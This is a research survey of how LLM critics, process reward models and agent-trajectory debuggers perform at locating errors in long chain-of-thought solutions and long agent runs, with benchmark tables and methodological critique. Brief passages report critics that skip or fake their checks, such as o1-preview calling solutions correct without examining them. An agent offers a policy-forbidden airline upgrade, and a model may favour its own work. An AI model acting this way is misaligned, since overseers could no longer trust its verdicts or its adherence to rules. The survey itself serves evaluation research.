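A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The working can run to thousands of tokens, and a reward model can rank two such chains correctly without locating a mistake in either. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, tested error localisation with DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long solutions in which people marked every section that contained an error. Critics did worse on longer solutions, while process reward models (PRMs) scored about the same at every length. The PRMs' scores were low throughout and depended heavily on the threshold the researchers chose, so they don't show that PRMs cope better with long outputs.

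### Sections instead of steps

Three reasoning models (QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) wrote the solutions. Just under half are for maths problems, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions average 4,418 tokens and range from 180 to 13,246.

Earlier benchmarks such as ProcessBench label individual steps. A long chain has so many steps, many of them trivial, that labelling each one would have been very slow, so GPT-4 was used to group neighbouring steps into sections, each covering one sub-task, such as analysing the problem or checking a calculation. The average solution has 16 sections of about 280 tokens each. People with master's degrees or doctorates judged each section, and where they found an error they recorded the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. Labelling cost about $15 per solution, or roughly $18,500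 in total.

A detector gets credit for flagging the right section even if it does so because of the wrong line. The section boundaries also depend on GPT-4, which a developer would have to run again on every new output. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead splits solutions at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence, because a language model's boundaries can change from one run to the next and the model may alter the text as it copies it.

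He and colleagues chose solutions in a way that limits what DeltaBench can measure. About 65% of the models' solutions had the right final answer, but the labellers mostly received ones that automatic checks had marked as probably wrong. The benchmark can show how often a detector flags correct sections in a flawed solution, but it provides little evidence about false alarms on long, error-free solutions, which are more common in ordinary use.

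### The first error or all of them

In ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark of 3,400 maths solutions, a detector has to give only the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) defines the benchmark's F1, which differs from the usual F1, as the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions in which the detector picks exactly the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions that it passes. A detector with shares of 60% and 90% scores 72%. In PRMBench, another benchmark of step-by-step reasoning, a detector has to find both the first wrong step and all the others, according to *GPRM* (2026).

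Asking for only the first error avoids arguments about whether a step is wrong if it correctly follows from an earlier mistake. But it makes a solution's total length nearly irrelevant. If the first error is in section 3 of 16, a detector can find it without reading the other 13 sections.

However, the position of the first error matters a great deal. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently, it will reach an error at step 3 without a false alarm 90% of the time, but an error at step 30 only 23% of the time. Some PRMs are also biased towards particular positions. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found that Math-Shepherd tends to report errors too near the beginning.

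Reasoning models sometimes backtrack after a mistake, so the first error in a chain may be one that the model has already dropped, while the error that led to the wrong answer comes much later. DeltaBench requires critics to list every wrong section, so they have to report both errors. However, about 68% of the models' reflections didn't lead to the right answer.

He and colleagues scored several critics in three ways on the same solutions.

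| Critic | Found any error | Found the first error | F1 for all wrong sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 69.2% | 57.0% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 50.9% | 36.9% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% | 29.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.7% | 22.3% | 18.6% |

The critics rank in the same order in every column, so any of these measures would do for choosing between them. But whether a critic seems good enough depends heavily on the measure. GPT-4-turbo finds something wrong in about seven out of ten flawed solutions, which could be adequate for deciding which solutions a person should read, but its output is a poor list of what to fix.

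### Scores on DeltaBench

GPT-4-turbo had the highest F1 of the 17 critics, and the best of the six PRMs scored 29.2%. He et al. averaged the F1 scores of individual solutions, so a row's F1 isn't the harmonic mean of its recall and precision.

| Detector | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Critic | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Critic | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
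| GPT-4o | Critic | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| o1-preview | Critic | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4% |
| Skywork PRM (7B) | PRM | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Most of these scores are lower than a detector could get by flagging every section. If a fifth of the sections in each solution were wrong, such a detector would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F1 of 33%, which is higher than the F1 of every PRM and all but three of the critics.

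Some critics failed because they skipped or rushed the check, rather than because they judged poorly. Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to answer the original question when the prompt asked them to check a solution, much as the generative reward models in the previous section often failed to return a usable verdict. OpenAI's o1-preview often declared solutions correct without examining them closely. Reasoning models had no advantage over ordinary ones in this test, although later benchmarks contradict this February 2025 result.

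### Why critics declined and PRMs didn't

Critics such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did fairly well on solutions of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but every critic's F1 was markedly lower between 4,000 and 7,000 tokens. He and colleagues think PRMs avoided this decline because they score sections one after another, while a critic has to evaluate the whole solution at once. Checking a proof in pieces relies on a similar idea.

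The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a PRM usually reads everything before the section it is scoring. Its input is therefore still long when it scores the later sections of a long solution. According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), most open PRMs accept only short inputs, such as 4,000 tokens, and the average DeltaBench solution is longer than that.

It seems more likely that the PRMs were already doing too badly on short solutions to get much worse on long ones. A detector that is bad at every length also produces a flat curve, so the flat curve here isn't evidence that PRMs trained on short solutions transfer well to long ones.

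The critics' decline is better evidence that detection gets worse on longer solutions, but it doesn't show that short training examples are the cause. The critics were general-purpose models following a prompt, and He and colleagues didn't vary the length of any detector's training examples. If anything, short training data should have hurt the PRMs, which are trained specifically to score solutions, but their performance stayed flat as solutions got longer.

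The critics may have done worse on long solutions for reasons other than length. Longer solutions probably answer harder problems, and they may contain more errors or different kinds of errors. Most detectors in the study were best at recognising calculation errors (36% F1 for DeepSeek-V3) and worst at recognising a badly chosen strategy (23%). If long solutions contain more strategy errors, critics will do worse on them even if length itself has no effect. F1 can also fall just because a smaller share of the sections is wrong. Experiments that plant an error at a set position avoid most of these problems, though the errors are less natural.

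### Thresholds from shorter solutions

He and colleagues flagged any section that a PRM scored more than one standard deviation below that PRM's average on DeltaBench. They didn't use thresholds from datasets of shorter solutions, such as ProcessBench, because they thought the datasets differed too much, especially in chain length, for those thresholds to be reliable.

If scores follow a bell curve, this rule flags about 16% of sections, but PRM scores may not follow one. If most of a PRM's scores are near zero, the threshold can fall below all of them, and the PRM flags nothing. Something like this may have happened to the Skywork PRM, which found only 2.5% of the errors.

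In an appendix, He and colleagues try a different threshold for each PRM. Skywork's F1 rises from 2.2% to 23.5%, and the best PRM's rises from 29.2% to 46.5%, which is higher than GPT-4-turbo's. They dismiss these scores as too generous because the rule forces every PRM to flag a fixed share of sections. But their main rule also makes a PRM flag a roughly fixed share, at least if its scores are bell-shaped.

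The appendix figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated rule of flagging the lowest 5% of scores, which would produce an average of 0.8 flags per solution. At the best PRM's reported precision of 40%, that would be about one correct flag for every three solutions, yet its reported recall was 74%. The rule probably flagged far more than 5% of sections. The scores still show how much the comparison between PRMs and critics depends on the choice of threshold.

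Ranking the sections avoids the problem with the threshold. He et al. took the five sections each PRM rated most suspicious in a solution and measured what share of the errors they contained, counting at most five errors. In a 16-section solution with up to five errors, random picks would average 31%. The best PRM scored 83% and the Skywork PRM 69%. Skywork's scores therefore helped locate the errors, but applying the threshold discarded nearly all of that information.

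This is a problem of calibration. A threshold chosen on short solutions works on long ones only if a given score corresponds to the same chance of error in both. A developer whose detector fails on long outputs should check the threshold before collecting long training examples, because the detector may already rank the parts well. The same may have been true of the probes in Google DeepMind's experiment, whose thresholds came from shorter prompts. Setting a threshold from unlabelled long outputs, as He and colleagues did, takes almost no work, but it flags a similar number of sections in a good batch of outputs as in a bad one. He and colleagues also don't report scores with the ProcessBench thresholds, so we don't know how much worse those thresholds would have performed.

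### Harder proofs and stronger critics

GPT-4-turbo and o1-preview are now very old models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer ones on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level maths problems. Most of the problems ask for something like a proof, not just a final number. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. They graded strictly, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or used a theorem without showing that the theorem applies.

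The scores below are the harmonic mean of the share of correct items a detector passes and the share of wrong items it catches. In the last column, a detector catches an error only if it identifies the first wrong step.

| Detector | Whole solution right or wrong | Each step right or wrong | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
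| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 53.8 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Every detector here was better at recognizing that a solution was wrong than at finding the first wrong step. GPT-5 got better at finding that step when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it marked wrong (75.7, up from 69.7). Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 10 points this way, but several weaker models scored lower. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model examine the solution more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps.

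On the first-error task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Wang and colleagues say Hard2Verify solutions are substantially longer than those in ProcessBench, but they average only 9.3 steps, and the mathematics is much harder. Difficulty looks like the larger cause of the drop, because critics that are better at solving such problems tend to rank higher, and the weak critics marked almost every step correct. Llama's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the wrong ones.

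Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as far below random guessing on this task. They put guessing at a score of 50, which assumes that a guesser names the right step half the time. A guesser that said "no error" half the time and otherwise picked one of nine steps at random would score about 10, so the PRMs did find some errors.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) introduced a PRM built for long reasoning, which allows a rough check on whether training on long chains helps. On Hard2Verify, it scored below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an ordinary PRM of the same size, both on individual steps (22.4 against 42.4) and on first errors (28.7 against 32.5). The two models differ in much besides training length, and the benchmark's solutions are tidy exam-style proofs instead of raw working. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that PRMs did poorly because they were trained on short chains.

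Weak detectors are sometimes too strict rather than too lenient. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logic and science, found that language models raised more false alarms than PRMs but missed fewer errors.

Wang and colleagues ran models from early 2026 on Hard2Verify. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on individual steps, no better than GPT-5. With their own, more detailed prompt, it scored 83.9, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and GLM-5.2, the best open model, 69.4. Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps, and 81.7% of its flags were right. This result is far better than any on DeltaBench, but 42% of the steps in Hard2Verify are wrong. If 15% were wrong, about 52% of its flags would be right at the same recall and false positive rate.

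Wang and colleagues say that a single judge is adequate for short outputs but breaks down on long reasoning. Their Hard2Verify scores show that most single judges miss many errors, but don't compare short solutions with long ones. They also ran part of their study on DeltaBench and say that a panel of open models beat leading commercial models on both benchmarks.

### Length as a clue to wrong answers

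A detector can also use length to guess that a solution is wrong. In Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps and got the smallest share of them right, and only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. This compares different models, but one model's longer solutions can also be wrong more often if it keeps trying new approaches on problems it can't solve.

Suppose correct solutions average 3,000 tokens and wrong ones 5,000, with a standard deviation of 2,000 in each group. If the lengths in each group follow a bell curve, token count alone would distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.76. A detector trained on data like these might learn to rely on length. It would then appear to work well on long solutions, because most of them would be wrong, but it would also reject long proofs that were correct.

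Asking a detector which section is wrong removes most of the advantage it gets from solution length, because length doesn't show where the errors are. Incorrect solutions also aren't always longer. In the DeltaBench pairs that Huang and colleagues used, the correct solutions were slightly longer. Researchers should check how well token count alone identifies incorrect solutions before reporting how well a detector does on whole solutions.

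### DeepCritic and RefCritic

Most of the critics above had no special training in finding errors. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for this task. A larger model commented on each step of a solution, then either commented again from a different angle or criticised its first comment, and merged the two. The small model learned to imitate 4,500 of these critiques. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correctly identifying the first wrong step or correctly finding none. The labels for this stage came either from Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled data or from an automatic method that checks whether a model can still reach the right answer from each step.

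Imitation raised the model's average ProcessBench score from 34.1 to 54.1, and reinforcement learning on the human labels then raised it to 67.1. GPT-4o scored 58.2. Reinforcement learning on the automatic labels instead raised the score to 63.5, so that stage could work without human labels, though less well. The imitation stage still relied on human labels, because Yang and colleagues kept only critiques whose verdicts matched those labels.

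DeepCritic's reinforcement learning used short solutions. Yang and colleagues limited each prompt, which holds the instructions, the problem and the solution, to 2,048 tokens. They also removed solutions with too many steps, because a detailed critique of every step would have exceeded the 8,192 tokens allowed for the reply. They expect training on longer solutions with more computing power would help, but they didn't test this. The average DeltaBench solution is more than twice as long as the 2,048-token prompt limit.

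*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic without needing labels for individual steps. The critic earns one reward for correctly judging whether the whole solution is right. When it correctly rejects a solution, the original model reads its comments and writes eight revised solutions, and the critic earns a second reward equal to the share that are right. A vague comment such as "check your algebra" should therefore earn less than one that leads to a correct revision.

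The team trained two 14-billion-parameter critics, one from Qwen2.5 and one from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. A separate model read each critique and extracted the step the critic had flagged as wrong. These are the ProcessBench scores, with the easiest problems on the left.

| Critic | Length limit in reinforcement learning | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
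| DeepCritic (7B) | 2,048-token prompt | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.9 | 57.2 |
| RefCritic, Qwen (14B) | 8,000-token sequence | 81.9 | 71.2 | 60.7 | 58.1 |
| RefCritic, R1 (14B) | 16,000-token sequence | 86.3 | 82.0 | 72.3 | 67.6 |

The critic with the highest token limit did best, but it also started from a much stronger model, which scored 68.8 on average before this training. During training, its critiques grew from about 3,000 tokens to 8,000. If the 16,000-token limit covers both the solution and the critique, the critique used about half of it. Examining each step more carefully leaves less room for the solution, which is a practical reason why developers train critics on short solutions.

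Neither paper gives the average length of its training or test solutions, and neither tests its critic on DeltaBench, although RefCritic's paper cites it. ProcessBench scores fall as the problems get harder, but harder problems usually need longer solutions, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The results show that training makes small critics much better at finding the first error in fairly short maths solutions. Nobody seems to have published results showing whether that improvement carries over to chains of 5,000 or 10,000 tokens for these critics.

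A critic can also locate an error correctly but explain it badly. Yang and colleagues' opening example is a solution to the problem of finding the smallest perfect square y² that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers starting with x. One step is the claim that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. This is true because x is even, but DeepCritic rejects the step on the grounds that y only has to be even, and Yang and colleagues present this as a success. The smallest sum is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, so y is 6, and both 4 and 8 are divisible by 4. The step skips its justification, which may be why it counts as an error, but DeepCritic's objection is mistaken.

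Tang, Xiang and colleagues also found that critics trained only by imitation often reached correct verdicts through poor reasoning. Imitation raised one critic's accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6% on a set of competition problems. But when the original model revised its solutions using that critic's critiques, it solved 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.5% using its own critiques. The 80.6% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model solved only 14.4% of these problems at the first attempt. On a representative sample of its solutions, a critic that called every solution wrong would be right about 86% of the time.

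Good explanations of defects seem to help models correct them. Wang and colleagues asked a model to retry 877 solutions in which their panel had found a defect. It got 76.2% right when it received a description of each defect and its severity, and 71.2% when it received only the step numbers.

### Models checking their own solutions

Developers often ask a model to check its own work because this doesn't require a second model. On DeltaBench, all three reasoning models that wrote the solutions were worse at finding errors in their own solutions than in the others'. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose F1 was 36% lower on its own solutions.

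A model may well miss its own mistakes because it repeats the reasoning that produced them. But DeepSeek-R1's mistakes may also be harder for any detector to find. Only 3.1% of its errors were calculation errors, which detectors recognise most easily, compared with 17.9% of QwQ's. R1 may therefore have had easier errors to look for when it checked the other models' solutions.

Hard2Verify gives some support to this second explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may not come from blindness to its own mistakes. GPT-5 did better on its own solutions than on Gemini's. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch for all three models, including Claude itself. There was some sign that Gemini favoured its own work when judging correct steps, as it accepted 92.9% of its own and only 85.1%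 of GPT-5's.

RefCritic improved the results of larger models more than their own criticism did. When QwQ attempted each problem 32 times, its most common answer was right 1.5 percentage points more often after RefCritic filtered out the attempts it judged wrong. QwQ's own filtering gained about 0.4 points. RefCritic had been trained to criticise and QwQ hadn't, so the difference could come from that training rather than from using a second model. To separate the two, researchers would need to give several models the same critic training and have each check the same solutions, including its own.

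## Benchmarks of errors in AI agents' work records

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) defines an agent's work record, or trajectory, as the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning steps and tool calls. It mixes text the agent wrote, such as a web search query, with text from outside, such as the page the search returned. To judge a step, a detector often has to compare it with an observation or instruction from much earlier in the record.

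Agents can also notice and fix a mistake, so a local error, meaning a mistake at any single step, doesn't always make the run fail. Researchers therefore usually give a detector failed runs and ask it to find the critical error, the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. Current models identify the critical step in nearly half of short failed runs but in fewer than one in five of the longest. We'd expect most of that decline because longer runs have more steps to choose from.

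### An airline booking that went wrong

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 49-step run in which an agent changes an airline reservation. The passenger wants different flights and an upgrade to business class if it costs $200 or less. The airline requires all flights in a reservation to be in the same cabin.

At step 9, the agent ignores the passenger's preferred hours when searching for flights. This local error does no harm because the next turn still produces a suitable flight. The agent then calculates that upgrading both flights would cost $408. The critical error comes at step 25, when the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152, which the policy forbids.

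The later errors follow from it. The booking system charges business fares for both flights, and the gift card doesn't cover the $725 total. The agent assumes the payment method is the problem. It tries another gift card, proposes a split payment that the system doesn't support, retries a card that has already failed, and then transfers the passenger to a human. A detector that flags the payment steps has found real errors, but fixing only the payment handling would leave the cause in place.

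*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the source of Qi and colleagues' definition of a critical error. A mistake is decisive if the task would have succeeded had the agent taken a correct action instead, with all earlier steps unchanged and all later steps correct. The critical error is the earliest decisive mistake.

Taken literally, this definition wrongly counts the harmless search error in the airline booking as decisive, because the run would have succeeded if the agent had searched properly at step 9 and made no mistakes after that. Qi and colleagues avoid this by telling annotators not to choose mistakes that the agent later corrects. *Aegis* (2025) instead uses the first unsuccessful subtask as its target, while annotators for Traverse, the benchmark in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), mark the first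 mistake. A detector's scores on these benchmarks therefore aren't directly comparable.

### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents answering research questions. Automatically designed teams produced 126 of the runs, none longer than 10 steps. The other 58 runs, by a hand-built team called Magentic-One, have 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed.

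The researchers prompted GPT-4o in three ways: to read the whole log at once, to read it step by step and stop at the first step it judged wrong, or to repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. These scores average the versions with and without the correct answer to the research question.

| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
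|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The 19.1% figure for random guesses looks too high for runs that average nearly nine steps. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 11.9% for the same runs, which would mean that two of the three methods clearly beat chance.

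GPT-4o named the right agent at least as often in long runs as in short ones. That's partly because all the long runs come from one team, whose web-browsing agent was at fault most often, and partly because the number of agents to choose from doesn't grow with every step.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 58 long runs into five groups by length. All three methods became less accurate at identifying the step where the error occurred as runs got longer, and their accuracy was close to 0% in runs of 93 to 130 steps. But each group contains only about a dozen runs, and a detector that was right 10% of the time would get all twelve wrong in more than a quarter of tests that size.

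When a guess within five steps counted as correct, reading the whole log at once scored 43% on the long runs and reading step by step scored 34%. Many of these runs are short enough for that 11-step window to cover much of the log, so random guesses would score about a third if the runs are spread evenly across the five groups.

Newer models do much better on the short runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached about 47% in Qi and colleagues' tests, and the best method in *CatchBench* reached 45%. Progress on the long runs has been slower. In *FALAT* (2026), a method that searches the dependencies between steps identified the right step in 46.0% of short runs and 29.1% of long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that commercial models did only modestly better on the long runs than much smaller open models.

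### TRAIL labels every error

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled every error they found instead of one per trajectory. Their 148 trajectories contain 841 errors, an average of 5.7 each. About 42% are formatting errors or failures to follow an instruction. Labelling and checking took nearly two hours per trajectory. Reviewers changed between 5% and 6% of the spans they checked, where a span is one recorded operation, such as a model or tool call.

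The research trajectories average about 287,000 tokens and the programming ones about 617,000. Location accuracy measures whether a model identified the spans with errors, and joint accuracy also requires it to identify the type of error correctly. A dash means the trajectories were too long for the model.

| Model | Location, research | Location, programming | Joint, research | Joint, programming |
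|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% | 23.8% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 53.5% | – | 9.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.2% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.4% | – | 4.7% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Location accuracy tended to fall as inputs got longer (correlation −0.38). TRAIL is better evidence than Who&When that models lose skill on longer inputs, because a model that can list several errors doesn't have to pick one step out of a growing number. But the programming trajectories also have more errors, about eight each compared with five in the other group, so a model that tends to list five errors would find a smaller share of them. The two groups also come from different agents, and the researchers gave the programming agent extra constraints partly to provoke mistakes.

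These models are well over a year old, and some may have been run with too little reasoning. On the research trajectories, o3's location accuracy rose from 33.1% at its lowest reasoning setting to 53.5% at its highest.

### TrajDebug and the 381 local errors

Qi and colleagues gave seven models failed runs from Who&When and AgentDebugBench and asked each model to identify the critical step. AgentDebugBench comes from *AgentDebug* and covers household tasks in a simulated environment, web research and online shopping. The models' average accuracy fell as the runs got longer.

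Three annotators looked for every local error in 50 of these runs. They found 381, or 7.62 per run, and longer runs had more. Each run has only one critical error, which leaves 331 others. The agents later repaired 205 of these, and 104 persisted to the end. The remaining 22 were never repaired but had no effect. For example, one agent counted four search results as two but never used the count. An error counted only if all three annotators marked it, and their agreement was moderate, so the true number may be higher.

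These counts suggest that a model could recognise errors and still score low. A detector that found all the local errors in a run and picked one at random would name the critical error roughly 13% of the time. If it first discarded the repaired and harmless errors, about three would remain per run, and it would pick the critical one about a third of the time.

TrajDebug, the method that Qi and colleagues built, tries to do this in three stages:

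1. A language model examines each step, with the recent history in detail and the distant history in summary. To report an error, it must quote both the mistaken text and whatever that text contradicts, such as an instruction or an earlier search result.
2. The model groups errors that contradict the same thing and decides whether the agent corrected each one. It keeps errors that caused an irreversible change or still affected the outcome, and corrected errors that used up more than half of the run.
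3. The model compares the remaining errors and chooses the one that best explains the failure.

In the airline booking, the first stage produced 15 reports. The second stage grouped them into nine errors and cut those to four, and the third correctly chose step 25.

Qi and colleagues tested TrajDebug on the two existing benchmarks and on TrajErrBench, their own set of 486 labelled failures in customer service and programming. With Qwen3-235B as the underlying model, TrajDebug averaged 34.1% across seven datasets, compared with 25.7% when they asked Qwen directly for the critical step. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.3% when asked directly, so using a better model gave most of the same improvement. On the programming runs, which average 120 steps, TrajDebug raised Qwen's accuracy from 17.4% (15 of 86) to 24.4% (21 of 86).

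Some of the gain may come from giving the model access to more of the run. With direct prompting, the researchers cut text that was too long, so the model could miss an error because the relevant passage had been removed.

They also gave the diagnoses to agents as advice for a second attempt at failed tasks. The average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with TrajDebug's advice and to 87.3% with advice from direct prompting, so better localisation helped, but apparently not by much. The comparison doesn't include agents that retried without advice, some of which would also have succeeded.

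### More candidates or less skill

A skilled detector, like a random guesser, is less likely to pick the right step as the number of steps grows. Suppose a detector gives every step a suspicion score and names the step with the highest score. If the scores of critical and other steps follow bell curves of equal width, and its AUC is always 0.82, it would name the right step 47% of the time among 9 steps but only 12% among 120.

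The third column below applies this calculation to the average length of each dataset. The others give Qi and colleagues' results.

| Dataset | Average steps | Expected at constant skill | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 8.7 | 47% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| AgentDebugBench, research | 28.7 | 27% | 30.6% | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 29.3 | 27% | 52.5% | 45.3% | 52.8% |
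| Who&When, long | 51.6 | 20% | 20.7% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AgentDebugBench, shopping | 51.8 | 20% | 32.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| AgentDebugBench, household | 60.0 | 18% | 19.0% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| TrajErrBench, programming | 119.7 | 12% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 24.4% |

Gemini never scores below the expected figure, and Opus scores below it only on the household tasks. The whole decline from 47% to 17% could therefore have happened without either model getting worse at judging individual steps. The calculation is rough, and it gives slightly low figures for datasets whose runs vary widely in length, such as the long Who&When runs, where about 25% would be fairer. It also can't rule out that greater length makes the models worse at judging steps while some other feature of the longer runs makes their errors easier to spot.

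Two results from Who&When support the same conclusion. When GPT-4o first named the responsible agent and then examined only that agent's steps, its accuracy at naming the faulty step in long runs rose from 7.9% to 12.3%, presumably because it had fewer steps to choose from. The *FALAT* method was 17 points less accurate at naming the step in long runs than in short ones, but 5 points more accurate at naming the agent.

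However, the number of steps can overstate the number of plausible candidates if mistakes tend to occur in one place. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which covers AI systems doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occur at the first step. A detector that always named that step would score 68.1%, compared with about 7% for random guesses. In one part of Traverse, runs have up to 123 steps, but the median first mistake is at step 14. Critical errors in TrajErrBench tend to come in the middle or later, so a detector can't rely on naming the first step there.

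Models may also lack information about what went wrong. Before people labelled TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues asked three models to suggest the critical step, and told them the task's full requirements and which checks the agent had failed. Claude Opus 4.6's suggestions matched the final labels for 48.8% of the programming runs, and GPT-5.4's matched 55.8%. The two models scored 17.4% and 10.5% when given only the run and the fact that it had failed. The runs were equally long in both cases, so length alone can't explain the low scores. The annotators saw the suggestions, which may have drawn some labels towards them.

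Labels are also less certain for long runs. Pairs of annotators chose the same critical step 91% of the time in customer service runs and 67% in programming runs. The programming figure excludes 24 of the original 110 runs because no two annotators had agreed on them. When people disagree this often, even a very good detector will sometimes be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

The larger number of candidates probably explains most of the decline in these benchmarks, with uncertain labels adding to it. TRAIL gives some reason to think that models also lose skill on very long inputs. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to add harmless steps to a failed run and compare the detector's AUC on individual steps before and after.

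### Whether the labelled step caused the failure

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested critical-step labels by restarting a coding agent many times from different points in each of 47 failed runs. They used the share of restarts that succeeded to estimate the agent's chance of success from each point, and called the step with the largest drop in that chance decisive.

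Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, searched the same runs for the first mistake. Only 7 of their 162 answers matched the decisive step. The agent's chance of success didn't drop at all at about two thirds of the steps they picked. Both GPT-6 models also flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, though some of those may have been real mistakes that the agent recovered from.

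A human annotator reported a mistake in only one of the successful runs. But Shen and colleagues could check ten of the steps the annotator labelled, and five of those caused no drop either. So a detector that reproduced human labels perfectly might still often miss the step that caused the agent to fail.

The labels could still be right. If an agent nearly always misreads a certain instruction, its chance of success is already low before the misreading, which then lowers it only slightly. Most of these checks also used only 16 restarts on each side of a step, too few to detect a small drop reliably.

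The difference still matters when deciding where to restart a failing agent. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting when the measured chance of success had fallen far enough would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model labelled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. Their measurements took an average of 331 restarts per run, which is too many for routine use.

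### Detectors trained on agent failures

Some detectors are trained on agent failures. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. *AgentDebug* introduces AgentDebugger-4B, which was trained on data labelled by language models and outperformed GPT-4.1 at detecting errors. The margins reported in *FALAT* imply that AgenTracer identified the right step in about 37% of Who&When's short runs and 24% of its long ones. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell more in relative terms, from 38.8% to 18.9%, but this comparison doesn't show whether longer training examples would have helped.

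Nobody seems to have published a comparison of detectors trained on short and long trajectories. The cost of labels is a likely reason, since *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step-level labels as expensive and often ambiguous.

Researchers may now have enough data to test whether detectors trained on short runs work on long ones. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with human labels for the root cause. A median of 48 steps follow the root cause, and in more than a quarter of the runs over 100 steps do. The best existing method they tested with DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the right step 13.2% of the time, and their own method reached 24.1%. To get a first answer, researchers could train one detector on the shortest third of these runs and another on the same number from the middle third, then test both on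 the longest third. Each run has one labelled root cause, so both detectors would also receive the same number of labels.

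## Errors spread across a document or a codebase

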